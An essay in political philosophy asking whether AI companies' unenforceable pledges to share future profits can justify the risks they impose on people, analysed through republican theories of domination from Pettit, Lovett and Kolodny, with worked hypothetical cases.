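# Can benefits that depend on an AI company's goodwill justify the risks it imposes? The republican objection

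## Pledged benefits as a reason for accepting risk

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) impose risks on people outside the company who never agreed to bear them. Part of the case for going ahead is that the gains will be very large and that everyone will share in them. But some of that sharing depends on promises that nobody can force the companies to keep. Can such promises help justify the risk?

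On a common-sense view, whether such benefits can justify the risks depends on how likely the company is to keep its word. Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the US political party, suggests a different answer. Republicans, above all the philosopher Philip Pettit, define freedom as the absence of domination. Domination is being subject to another party's power to interfere in one's choices at its own discretion, whether or not it uses that power. Their stock case is an enslaved person whose kind master lets him do whatever he wants. Republicans consider the enslaved person unfree because the master could interfere at any moment, even if he never does. If dependence on a kind master is objectionable, then perhaps dependence on a kind company is too, and perhaps benefits that rest on its kindness cannot justify risks that benefits people had a right to could justify.

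### How AI companies set benefits against risks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. A paragraph later he names the risks: losing control of AI systems, their use for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He argues that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves AI to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless.

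These benefits come from the technology itself, and a new drug may reach patients through ordinary medicine whatever its maker thinks about sharing. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), the heads of OpenAI, add an aim about wealth, writing that everyone should have an opportunity for "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates". On the same page they describe themselves as "clear-eyed about the risks". Anthropic has since announced a fund to hold some of its own shares for public purposes. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that AI may create enormous economic value but could also bring instability to many workers, so this benefit responds to a particular harm.

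None of these statements contains an explicit argument that a promised share of the proceeds makes the risk acceptable. But talk of weighing benefits against risks is common. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recently joined the trust that can appoint members of Anthropic's board. In remarks that Anthropic published, he described the company's governance as an attempt to ensure that AI's long-run benefits for humanity "far outweigh the risks". When benefits are weighed against risks, it matters who receives them. Profit for a company's stockholders is a poor reason for endangering strangers. A promise to share that profit provides a better reason, because the people at risk would also gain.

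In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) resists the question of whether the benefits are worth the risks, at least when people ask it as though disaster had a fixed probability. He replies that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it. This is a fair correction, but the risk still needs a justification. He accepts that nobody can bring it to precisely zero, and whatever remains falls on people who mostly had no say in it. To the extent that the danger depends on the builders' choices, everyone else's safety does too, and republicans are troubled by that kind of dependence.

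*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' estimates of the chance that each of 24 AI risks would lead to a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Assuming business as usual, the experts put that chance at 10% or more for 18 of the risks. Assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, they still put it above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so these are not the odds of mass death. The estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies, but people who hold such opinions can hardly treat the risk as trivial.

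### The basic terms

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) defines imposing a risk as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else. In the AI cases at issue here, the people on whom the risk falls (the exposed) have not agreed to it. One of the paper's cases comes from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. The boy's father did not want to be the cars' "real-world mistake", and his wife complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to take part in the test. The boy was unhurt, so if the family had a legitimate complaint, it was about the risk and about who had decided on it.

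Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, points out that anyone who drives to work imposes a small risk on others, since the brakes may fail. A rule that required everyone's consent would end driving and much else. So something other than consent must be able to justify at least some risks, and the obvious candidate is the good that the risky activity does. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, of a book by the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, scholars of the morality of risk have often treated weighing costs against benefits as the only realistic and sensible test. The reviewer finds that answer simplistic. The argument over pledges arises even within this test, because someone who accepts it still has to decide which benefits count.

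A benefit pledge is a public statement by a company or its owners that they will share future gains, where the intended recipients cannot enforce it. An honest, generous statement that is very likely to come true is still a pledge if the company could change its mind and the recipients could do nothing about it. A pledge differs from compensation, which goes to people whom the activity has harmed. A company can pledge money to everyone it exposes to risk, including the great majority who will not be harmed.

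A secured entitlement, by contrast, is a benefit that its recipients have a right to claim and that the giver cannot withdraw unilaterally. An employee can sue for last month's wages, but if the contract leaves the Christmas bonus to the employer's discretion, the employee can only hope for it. Even if the employer has paid the bonus every year for twenty years and the employee has planned family holidays around it, the employer may still not owe it.

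The usual way to put a figure on something uncertain is to calculate its expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $50. Each ticket pays either $500 or nothing, and $50 is roughly the average over a great many tickets. Losses work the same way, so one can compare a small chance of a grave harm with a larger chance of a modest gain.

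### Three views of what a pledge can justify

On the discounting view, a pledge counts towards justifying a risk in proportion to the chance that the company will keep it. Whether the recipients could enforce the pledge matters only to the extent that it changes that chance.

On the entitlement-only view, only secured entitlements count towards justifying a risk, so an unsecured pledge does not count, however likely the company is to keep it.

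On the mixed view, unsecured benefits count, but the domination that comes with them is a harm to be weighed against them. Two pledges of the same size and reliability may therefore justify different amounts of risk if one leaves its recipients more subject to the company's discretion.

The entitlement-only view of AI pledges is built from republican work on related subjects and should not be attributed to Pettit himself. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that some risk impositions are wrong because whoever imposes them has unchecked power. *Digital Domination* (2025) extends the republican idea of freedom to AI. The entitlement-only view requires at least two further claims. The first is that power over a benefit can dominate people, as power over a danger can. The second is that a benefit which comes with domination cannot help to justify the danger. Someone who accepted the first claim but rejected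 the second would be close to the mixed view.

Critics of AI companies' promises often have the simpler worry that the money will never arrive. In *Collective ownership of AI*, Furendal (2024) considers the Windfall Clause, a proposal for companies to pledge in advance to give away part of their future AI profits. He expects it to remain "an empty promise" because companies such as OpenAI have retreated from their earlier ideals. This is a judgement about likelihood, and a defender of the discounting view could accept all of it. A better record from the companies would weaken this objection but not the entitlement-only view.

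*Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report, includes reactions to Anthropic's fund that show both kinds of worry. Brian Mittendorf, who teaches accounting at Ohio State University, thought the announcement reflected an intention to act in future more than a present action. Gary Marcus, a longtime commentator on AI, objected that Anthropic was courting public favour "while still holding control". Marcus's remark is closer to the republican complaint, since a company can pay out every cent and still hold control. But it is one line on social media, and he may have meant only that control makes it easier for the company to go back on its pledge.

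### An invented example

Actual pledges are vague about sums and recipients, and nobody knows the true probability of the harms, so a hypothetical case with fixed figures is useful. Suppose a company's AI system adds 1 in 1,000 to each exposed person's chance of dying, and the loss from a death is valued at $10 million. Economists derive figures of this size from the extra pay people want for slightly more dangerous work, not from a price at which anyone would agree to die. US regulators use similar figures to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The expected loss is then $10,000 for each exposed person.

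The company did not ask the people it puts at risk for their agreement, and they have no practical way to avoid the risk. But it has publicly pledged to pay each of them $50,000 out of its future profits, or to pay their heirs if they die. No contract or statute makes the pledge binding, so the company could drop it at any time and nobody could sue.

The size of the pledge is deliberately favourable to the company. An offer of $5,000 would be less than the expected loss even if payment were certain, so people who disagree about unsecured benefits could still agree that it was too small. The actual offer of $50,000 is large enough that the verdict depends on what an unenforceable promise is worth. Reaching that verdict requires six judgements, and their order matters because some arise only if earlier ones are answered in a certain way.

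1. Does the company dominate the exposed? It has put them in danger without asking, but a driver does that too. Much depends on whether anyone else, such as a regulator or the exposed themselves, can direct or stop what the company does.
2. If it does, does the domination extend to the benefit? A stranger who decides not to give you $50,000 has not obviously interfered with you. If the company's power over the money is like the stranger's, republicans may object to the risk and have nothing special to object to in the pledge.
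3. What is the pledge worth once one discounts it? This calls for an estimate of the chance that the company pays, and everyone except a strict defender of the entitlement-only view needs one.
4. Does security add anything beyond a better chance of payment? Imagine that the company is exactly as certain to pay of its own accord as it would be under a court order. Someone who sees no difference between the two cases has no reason to leave the discounting view.
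5. Does the benefit bear on the risk in the right way? In the example the money goes to the same people who face the danger, which real companies rarely promise. Even so, one may doubt whether cash is the sort of thing that can make up for a chance of death that nobody agreed to, and whether cash that the company may withhold can do so.
6. What would secure the benefit? If the trouble with the $50,000 is that the company can take it back, the remedy is some arrangement under which it cannot, and one then has to ask who could enforce that arrangement and who could undo it.

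## How to tell whether one party dominates another

### The kindly master

Republicans think an enslaved man is obviously unfree even if his kind master leaves him alone, since he does as he likes only because the master lets him. They therefore reject the view that freedom is simply the absence of interference, which implies that he is free or very nearly so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes other awkward results of equating freedom with non-interference. The kind master's slaves would be freer than a cruel master's. A slave who gradually learned his master's moods and how to avoid provoking him would become freer every year. These slaves are certainly better off, but calling them freer sounds odd.

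In *Freedom and Actual Interference*, Goldwater (2020) explains the argument that slavery is a paradigm of unfreedom, so a theory that cannot explain why a slave is unfree has failed. But an enslaved man lacks more than protection from his master's whims. The law also treats him as property, and his neighbours treat him as an inferior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Callum Zavos MacRae thinks the complaint against slavery was always about unequal status. If that is right, we can learn less about power in general from the example than Pettit supposes.

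The idea is old. Mantzavinos (2021) recounts in *A Dialogue on Republicanism* that Roman law distinguished people who lived under their own jurisdiction from people in the power of a master, or *dominus*. In seventeenth-century England, Algernon Sidney wrote that someone who serves the gentlest master is as much a slave as someone who serves the worst. Richard Price, a minister who supported the American colonists, argued in the 1770s that people under the power of masters were not free, however kindly their masters treated them. His friend Joseph Priestley had already applied the idea to taxes, arguing that if Parliament could make the colonists pay one penny, it could make them pay "the last penny they have".

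Later liberals such as Jeremy Bentham instead defined freedom as the absence of interference. The historian Quentin Skinner revived interest in the older view in the 1980s, and Pettit developed it into a political theory.

### Pettit's definition

In *Freedom as Antipower* (1996), Pettit wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it has "the capacity to interfere", "with impunity and at will", "in certain choices that the other is in a position to make". In his book *Republicanism* (1997), he changed "with impunity and at will" to "on an arbitrary basis".

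In Pettit's sense, you interfere with someone when you more or less intentionally make their choices worse. A passenger who unknowingly takes your favourite seat on the train spoils your plan but does not interfere with you. A neighbour who dislikes your cycling could interfere by wrecking your bicycle, by threatening to slash its tyres whenever you ride, or by convincing you that the road is closed. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, describes these as removing an option, replacing it with a penalised one, and misrepresenting it. Whether withholding a benefit also counts as interference is a separate question.

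One party dominates another only if it can interfere "with impunity and at will", which Pettit explains in his 2024 chapter as the ability to interfere with little or no difficulty or danger. This condition is meant to exclude mere physical ability, since otherwise everybody would dominate everybody. A neighbour with a knife is physically able to slash your tyres tonight, but he cannot do it at will if the police would come and a court would make him pay.

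This does not cover every case, because the police may never catch a neighbour who comes at night. The philosopher Henry Richardson thinks a theory is mistaken if it implies that there is domination in such a case. A defender of Pettit can reply that domination comes in degrees and is very slight in a street with working police.

The last part of the definition ties domination to particular choices. A club secretary may have complete discretion over who gets the best table at the annual dinner but no say in where the members live or worship. Pettit is mainly concerned with what he calls basic liberties, such as speech, religion, association, movement and changing one's job.

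### From arbitrary power to uncontrolled power

Pettit used to call power arbitrary when nothing forced its holder to track the interests of the people under it, as those people would state them. The word could mislead, because in ordinary English an arbitrary decision is random or unreasoned, but a master may be predictable and have a reason for everything he does. In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) preferred to speak of uncontrolled power. On the resulting view, as Moen (2023) puts it in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, you are free if others cannot interfere with you just as they please.

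In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she pleads and he refuses, he interferes with her, but on her instructions. If Bob had instead taken the key without asking because he was worried about her, his motive would be just as kind and the cupboard would still be locked, but he would be deciding for her whether she could open it.

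Philosophers disagree about how much the new word changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism treats the word as a clearer name for the same idea. Samuel Arnold and John Harris, however, think that Pettit's earliest view was about whether power serves the public's interests, and that this view was his best.

Under the older wording, which tests whether power serves people's interests, a company that treats everyone well has at least the beginning of a defence. The defence is weak, because that wording also requires something to force the company to serve those interests. Good treatment is no defence at all if the test is whether people control the power, because it gives them no say.

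The company also cannot solve the problem by resolving to behave well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination reports Pettit's 2012 view that domination lessens only when some outside check removes the option of interfering or puts it out of mind. An internal obstacle would count only if it disabled the powerful party, as a deep-seated neurosis might. Republicans call the underlying requirement robustness, meaning that people must be safe from interference both now and if the powerful party changes its mind. Some critics reply that this is only an obscure way of talking about how probable interference is. Their objection matters most when the powerful party is very reliable.

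### Companies, governments and shared control

Republicans worry about domination by both private parties and the state. An AI company, however large, is a private party. The law can protect people from private parties by criminalizing some acts and letting victims sue. It can also give special rights to people in weak positions, such as workers and consumers, and let them protect themselves through unions or class actions. But a government with enough power to restrain a large company also has enough power to dominate the public.

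Pettit argues that state coercion need not dominate anyone if citizens share control of the state equally. They exercise that control through elections and by contesting official decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. Contesting decisions requires information, so Pettit also wants independent media and statistical offices. Someone who loses under these arrangements, say because a new road will run past her house, should be able to attribute the loss to tough luck and have no reason to think the government is hostile or indifferent to people like her.

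This is a demanding standard, and hardly any individual citizen has meaningful control over a modern state. Still, a resident who can object at a public inquiry, appeal and vote has some influence that she usually lacks when a company decides in private.

Pettit thinks only agents can dominate. A company is an agent because its members are organised to make plans and carry them out together. An industry usually isn't an agent, so a complaint about domination by "the AI industry" has to be about particular companies, or companies acting together. Other theorists think markets, laws and social norms can dominate people without any agent behind them. Pettit says these make it easier for particular agents to dominate.

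### Degrees of domination and the eyeball test

The 2024 chapter lists several ways in which power over a choice can vary. The powerful party may hold the power briefly, as a mugger does, or permanently, and may or may not use it. It may be able to block an option, or only to make it more burdensome or misrepresent it. It may face many obstacles to interfering or few, and may find interfering more or less agreeable.

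Congeniality is a surprising item on the list because it makes the master's temperament relevant after all. Perhaps Pettit means an aversion so strong that the master could not bring himself to interfere, which would fit what he wrote in 2012. If he means ordinary reluctance, then kindness does reduce domination somewhat.

Pettit uses the eyeball test to judge how much protection is enough. People pass it if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from an imbalance in the power to interfere. Because the test depends on whether they have good reason for fear, a tenant whose landlord could evict her tomorrow fails it even if she feels none. A timid tenant passes if her landlord can do nothing to her, however afraid she is. Pettit lets local standards settle what counts as a good reason, so the test will not resolve every close case.

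### Lovett's account

The political theorist Frank Lovett offers conditions that are easier to check. In his 2010 account, one party dominates another when it has more power in their relationship, no effective rules constrain how it uses that power, and the other party depends on the relationship. The more a party would lose by leaving, the more dependent it is. A worker who could get an equally good job next week depends very little on her present employer.

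Lovett and Pettit differ most over rules. In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Lovett argues that power stops being arbitrary when publicly known rules reliably constrain it, whoever wrote them. He imagines a ruling group that governs everyone else for its own benefit. The others persuade it to write its privileges down and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favour the rulers, but Lovett thinks the others are now less dominated, because the rulers can no longer do whatever they please. He even suggested that South African apartheid might no longer have been a form of domination if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, though it would still have been oppressive for other reasons. On Pettit's view, the subordinate group would still be under a power it did not control.

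An officer who must follow a rulebook has less power over the person in front of him, but the group that writes the rulebook has as much power as before. A company that binds its staff with strict published policies may therefore reduce domination by its employees without reducing domination by the company itself.

Lovett has since dropped the requirement of unequal power because of an argument by Andreas Schmidt. Schmidt imagines two equally skilled gunslingers in a place without law. Each can kill the other by drawing first, so each seems to dominate the other.

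### The test as a set of questions

These accounts can be turned into questions about any two parties, A and B.

1. Which of B's choices could A make worse, and how? If there are none, A does not dominate B.
2. What would it cost A to do so? Only penalties that somebody would actually enforce count.
3. Who controls the limits on A's power? For Lovett it is enough that effective public rules bind A. For Pettit, B must also have a share in controlling them.
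4. What would it cost B to leave?
5. Would the answers be the same if A took a dislike to B? Any protection that depends on A's good nature has to be left out.

A receptionist has worked for six years at a dental practice in an American state where the owner can dismiss her at any time without giving a reason. The owner is friendly and has never dismissed anyone.

The owner can end her job or cut her hours. He can also use the threat of dismissal to influence other choices, such as whether she refuses to work on Saturdays. Interviewing Pettit in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Mounk worries that employers can dismiss people for inconvenient political speech, so her choices outside work may be at risk too.

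The owner could dismiss the receptionist with little trouble beyond that of hiring someone else. The law forbids dismissal on certain grounds, such as race, but an owner who need not give a reason can easily hide a forbidden one. She has no union and no right to a hearing. The owner promises fair treatment in the staff handbook, but can rewrite it.

Leaving would be much harder for her. She would have to find another job, and Pettit points out in the interview that a dismissal is a bad mark on a worker's record. Her contract may also forbid her to work for another dentist for a year. The owner's friendliness doesn't protect her, since it would disappear if he came to dislike her.

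So the owner dominates her, though not in everything. Pettit finds a lot of domination in American workplaces, but says that "it's not wide and it's not deep" compared with a slave owner's. He does not think signing the contract removes the problem, because people can agree to a relationship in which the other side dominates them.

Some changes to the facts would alter the verdict. If three practices nearby would hire her tomorrow on the same terms, and her contract allowed it, she would depend on the owner much less. If the law required a good reason for dismissal and gave her an appeal to an independent tribunal, the owner could still dismiss her for repeatedly missing work. She might be worse off than under a lenient owner with full discretion, but she would no longer keep her job merely because he let her.

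### Two mistakes

One party can be much richer than another without dominating it. Pettit accepts that some people in a free society will travel by private plane while others cannot, provided that the rich have no uncontrolled power over the rest. A student in Mantzavinos's dialogue observes that a poor peasant can be free and a wealthy courtier can be a servant. Inequality is still a sign of where domination is likely, since people who lack basic necessities may have to accept whatever terms others offer. But an AI company's high valuation is not enough to show that it dominates anyone. One also has to identify which choices it can interfere with.

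The other mistake is to assume that a party that behaves well does not dominate. Mantzavinos uses one of Pettit's favourite examples, Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nineteenth-century law gives Torvald great power over his wife, Nora, but he dotes on her and denies her little apart from macaroons, which she hides in her skirts. Nora has nearly all the latitude that a woman of her time could want, but only for as long as Torvald is willing. His good conduct helps us predict how he will treat her, but it is little evidence of what he has the power to do.

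The philosopher Marilyn Friedman disagrees. She suggests that one party dominates another only by interfering or trying to interfere, partly because Pettit's view casts suspicion on loving carers, who could always harm the people in their care. Victoria Costa points out that on Friedman's view, a woman who avoids her husband's interference by flattering him is not dominated, which seems wrong.

Ian Shapiro gives a harder example. A playground bully is strong enough to beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows he attacks only the black children. It is hard to believe that he dominates the white children just as much. A republican can reply that the black children suffer a further wrong, since the bully actually beats them. That seems true, but a republican who says this concedes that domination is only part of what matters about power.

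### AI companies and their users

Matthew Hamilton, in *Digital Domination*, applies Pettit's 1996 definition to the companies behind social media and online advertising. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements for rings do not appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment.

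The comparison is weak because the advertiser is not trying to make the man's choices worse, and the man can protect himself with two clicks. Hamilton has better evidence from a Facebook experiment in which changing the mix of positive and negative posts people saw changed the emotional tone of their own posts. He acknowledges research suggesting that fears about social media algorithms are exaggerated, but says the algorithms' potential influence compromises freedom whether or not they radicalise anyone. This is right if the companies have the power and do not use it. But if the research shows that the companies cannot change people's beliefs much, they lack the capacity to interfere in this respect, and Pettit's definition does not apply.

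Hamilton also discusses Victor Miller, who used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. OpenAI blocked Miller's access. Hamilton allows that this may have been a reasonable decision but, as in the kindly master argument, objects that a private company made it and that the people it affected had little way to challenge it.

Hamilton argues that users cannot easily leave a company such as Google, because avoiding its data collection would mean disconnecting almost entirely from the internet, even for work. Someone who did leave would still live under politicians whom other users had elected. He gives companies some credit for controls such as Apple's option to stop apps from tracking people, but by Pettit's standard, a control that the company can remove next year offers little protection. Hamilton's main proposals are for public institutions, including international ones, that can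 hold the companies to account.

Jamie Susskind's book *The Digital Republic* also draws on republican ideas. Susskind argues that algorithms should be technically sound and meet the community's moral standards, as democratic processes determine them. Hamilton objects that those standards may still leave some members of the community subject to domination.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* that automated government could reduce domination. An algorithm has no will of its own, so nobody is subject to its will. It leaves officials less discretion, and its decisions do not depend on whether an official is hungry or in a bad mood. But they argue that if a bank, for example, uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge its decisions, and citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials. Otherwise the algorithm may "simply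 transmit the will of its creators". As with Lovett's rulebook, automation removes the clerk's discretion but not that of whoever writes the program. A system with aims of its own would raise a further problem, and Robert Sparrow has argued that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master.

Unlike users, the people whom the invented company exposes to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death may have no dealings with it, and they cannot avoid the danger by closing an account. It is less clear that the company interferes with them in Pettit's sense, because it does not endanger them in order to restrict their choices. But it endangers them knowingly and could reduce the risk if it chose. Maheshwari and Nyholm's work on dominating risks supports treating unchecked power of this kind as domination. If that is right, whether the company dominates these people depends on whether anyone can check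 it. If they could call on a regulator with the power to halt the system, they would be much less at the company's mercy. Without such a regulator, the company dominates them even if it is doing its best to keep them safe.

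## When power over a benefit counts as domination

Even if the hypothetical company dominates the people it exposes to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, because no regulator can stop it, it does not necessarily dominate them through the $50,000 it has pledged. Domination is the power to interfere at will, and withholding a gift is not normally interference. For example, a stranger on a bus who does not give you $20, even out of spite, leaves you no poorer than you were.

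Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, treats a choice as a set of options that a person can take or leave as she wishes. Receiving $50,000 from the company is not an option in this sense, because the people exposed to the company's risks cannot get the money just by choosing to. The company therefore removes no option from any choice they had if it keeps the money.

In his 2024 chapter, Pettit adds that offering someone a reward only adds to her options, provided she can refuse it. A pledge is the prospect of such an offer. It may make people better off, and breaking it returns them to where they would have been without it. So republicans who object to the pledge must explain either how withholding a benefit could amount to interference or why domination does not require interference. Theorists disagree about what kind of power domination is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy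 lists this among the three main disputes about domination.

### The pharmacist's refusal

Pettit has accepted since 1997 that some refusals count as interference. In *Civic Republican Medical Ethics*, which applies republican theory to healthcare, Tom O'Shea quotes Pettit's example from *Republicanism* of "the pharmacist who without good reason refuses to sell an urgently required medicine". Pettit also gives the example of a judge who spitefully sends an offender to prison, denying him the established alternative of community service.

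Pettit's reason was that we can judge whether an act worsens someone's choices only by comparing the result with a baseline, which depends on the context. A customer with a prescription and enough money can ordinarily buy her medicine, so the pharmacist removes an option she already had merely by not selling it to her. The same reasoning applies to a pharmacist who agrees to sell but demands an extortionate price. O'Shea extends it to a company that has a monopoly on a drug and raises the price enormously because patients have nowhere else to go.

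Most help is different, because someone who refuses it ordinarily just fails to provide an extra benefit. O'Shea mentions hospital staff who decide whether a patient gets priority for physical rehabilitation or a few more sessions of psychotherapy, and friends who may or may not be willing to drive someone who has trouble walking. If domination requires a power to interfere, having discretion over such help does not amount to domination.

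A pledge that has never paid anything seems closer to the lift from a friend than to the medicine. Nobody has ever been able to collect $50,000 from the company the way a customer can buy medicine at a posted price. But if the company paid every January for ten years and families came to budget around the payment, they would have something like the customer's ordinary expectation, and stopping the payments would look more like the pharmacist's refusal.

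A republican might prefer to measure interference against what people are entitled to rather than what they have come to expect. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, a critic of republicanism, thinks interference is either an invasion of someone's body or property or an act that leaves her choices worse than she is entitled to. Pettit says this is not very different from his own view. By this measure, the company interferes by keeping the $50,000 only if it already owes that money to the people exposed to the risk. They have no legal claim to it, so the debt would have to be moral. A republican who takes this line must first show that the company owes them the money, and cannot do so from the idea of domination alone.

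### Need and the cost of doing without

Another response is to define domination without requiring interference. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, Lovett defines it as dependence on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power. According to O'Shea, Lovett denies that a power to make people's options worse matters more to domination than a power to make them better. An enormous retailer has great power over its suppliers because of what it can offer them. A jam maker who sells most of her jam to one supermarket has good reason to accept its terms, even if the supermarket would respond to a refusal only by not ordering from her next year.

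On this account, whether power over a benefit counts as domination depends heavily on how hard it would be to do without the benefit. An AI company might send $1,000 a month each to a dentist and a former translator. The dentist earns $180,000 a year and saves the money for holidays. The translator has two children, no other income and a rent of $900. The company could stop both payments with one email. If it did, the translator would lose her flat, while the dentist would only be annoyed.

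O'Shea accepts that it may sound odd to say that a power to make someone better off could make her less free. He finds the claim more plausible when the power concerns basic needs, the relationship is hard to leave and the person has few alternatives. He leaves open whether to call this domination, and says only that it threatens freedom in comparable ways. Pettit comes closer to calling it domination. He writes that people who are homeless, hungry or in urgent need of medical care may have to depend on "philanthropic or exploitative offers" and are thereby exposed to domination. Philanthropists and exploiters have very different motives, but a person who cannot reasonably refuse their offers is vulnerable to both.

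A person can also stop needing a benefit without any change in the giver. If the translator could claim enough public support to cover her rent and food, the company would have little more power over her than over the dentist. O'Shea likewise argues that people who rely on relatives for care are less beholden to them when they have an alternative, even if they never use it.

Some writers doubt that being able to leave is enough to prevent domination. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists dominate workers even when the workers can easily change firms, and even when a basic income would let them give up employment altogether. This may be true of workplaces, where an employer gives orders to whoever stays. But someone who only receives money from a company takes no orders from it, and if she can also do without the money, it is hard to see what control the company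 has over her.

A definition of domination can also be too broad. If one person's need and another's discretion to meet it were sufficient, a rich man would dominate every sick person whose treatment he could afford, including people he has never heard of. Lovett can avoid this result because he requires a social relationship. Paying someone every month creates one, and so, arguably, does promising money to a particular group and encouraging them to count on it. A promise to benefit humanity hardly creates a relationship with anyone in particular.

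### When the giver caused the need

If a man burns down your house and then lets you sleep in his spare room, you have a complaint against him that you would not have against a kind neighbour who made the same offer. You may depend just as much on either of them for a bed, but the arsonist owes you a house and is treating part of what he owes as a favour.

Thomas Paine made an argument of this kind about land in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He held that the earth in its natural state had belonged to everyone, and that private ownership of land had deprived most people of their share without compensating them. He proposed a national fund, financed by a tax on inheritances, that would pay everyone, rich or poor, £15 at twenty-one and £10 a year from the age of fifty. "It is a right, and not a charity, that I am pleading for," he wrote. Paine blamed the system, and faulted the landowners of his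 own day only if they opposed the remedy.

An AI company whose products replace people's work might owe them something on similar grounds. Pettit discusses new technology that makes hard-earned skills redundant but does not treat the loss itself as domination, because nobody need intend it. He wants welfare laws to support the people affected, partly so that nobody can exploit their situation by getting them to sign contracts that are likely to leave them dominated. Their complaint is against the state, because it can put things right. He warns that looking for someone to blame can distract us from repairing institutions.

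Pettit seems right that the cause of the need does not affect how much power the giver has. An oil company that supported the redundant translator at its own discretion would have as much power over her as the company whose software replaced her. The cause is relevant to what the giver owes. If the AI company owes her compensation and withholds it, it leaves her worse off than she is entitled to be, which counts as interference on Kolodny's test.

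It may be difficult to say which company owes her anything, because her employer dismissed her after buying software that several developers could have supplied. Danger is sometimes easier to trace to one company, but being endangered does not by itself make people depend on a pledge. Of every 1,000 people whom the invented company exposes to danger, about 999 will not be harmed by its system and will have the same jobs and rent as before. They may well have a moral claim against the company for endangering them, but most of them do not need its $50,000.

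### Leverage over what people say and do

Mary Wollstonecraft wrote in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792) that "it is justice, not charity, that is wanting in the world." Elsewhere in the book, she described what can happen to daughters whose parents leave them no money. They depend on their brothers, who may be decent men but who "give as a favour" what the sisters had an equal right to. A docile sister can live in reasonable comfort until her brother marries and his wife sees her as an intruder and a burden on the household.

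People who hope to receive a benefit, or keep receiving one, have a reason to please whoever controls it. A museum director who hopes for a second grant from an oil family may decide against an exhibition on climate change, even though nobody in the family has mentioned it to her.

Pettit, however, does not count this as domination. In a note to the 2026 paper, he says that a person may have good reason to defer to someone whose affection or patronage she wants, but that this is irrelevant to the eyeball test, which concerns only the power to interfere. He needs a restriction like this, because otherwise every nephew who is polite to a wealthy aunt would count as unfree.

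The translator's position differs from the nephew's, and Pettit's own definition of interference can explain why. It includes making it more likely that choosing an option will have a consequence the person wants to avoid. At present the translator can criticise the company in a newspaper and still pay her rent. If the company made a practice of cutting off its critics, she could criticise it only at the risk of losing her home. A company that can cut off its critics at will has power over her speech even if it never does so. Republicans can therefore say that the company's discretion over the money gives it power over a basic liberty, without having to say that she is unfree with respect to the money itself.

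This argument works best for people who already rely on a payment. Suppose the invented company announces that it will pay the $50,000 only to people who have never campaigned against it. Someone who was not expecting the money could see this as an offer to buy her silence and could turn it down, but someone who has lived on the company's payments for five years would see it as a penalty for speaking.

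Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) illustrates the difficulty. A slave owner beats a slave every morning. One evening he proposes to skip the next day's beating if the slave does a disagreeable task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Most people would say the owner is threatening the slave, and if they are right, what usually happens cannot always be the baseline. A company that owes people compensation therefore cannot turn a threat into an offer merely by never having paid any.

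The company also has more leverage over individuals if it can choose among them. Pettit says that a local council would have dominating power over the residents of one part of town if it could discriminate against them. A company that had to pay everybody or nobody could not punish a single critic. It might still influence a legislature by warning that a new tax would leave less to share. Companies already do something similar when they threaten to move a factory abroad. This problem concerns their influence on public decisions more than their power over each recipient.

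The sister's position is also humiliating in a way that Pettit's theory may not capture. Kolodny's own theory is about subordination, or being ranked as another person's inferior. In his view, a person with power over someone can subordinate her by accepting gifts she gives to placate him, and she can submit to him by feeling grateful that he uses the power kindly. This theory fits a family well but applies less easily to a company, because Kolodny holds that only individual people can be each other's superiors and inferiors. A recipient might therefore be subordinate to a company's founder but not to the company.

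### Philanthropists and their critics

Recent critics of philanthropy make related complaints about large donors. Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that giving is often an exercise of power as well as generosity. A donor may gain influence over matters the public should decide, such as how a city runs its schools, or may attach conditions to a gift because he thinks he knows what is good for the recipients. Her main concern is equality among citizens, which a donor can undermine even if no one depends on him for their livelihood.

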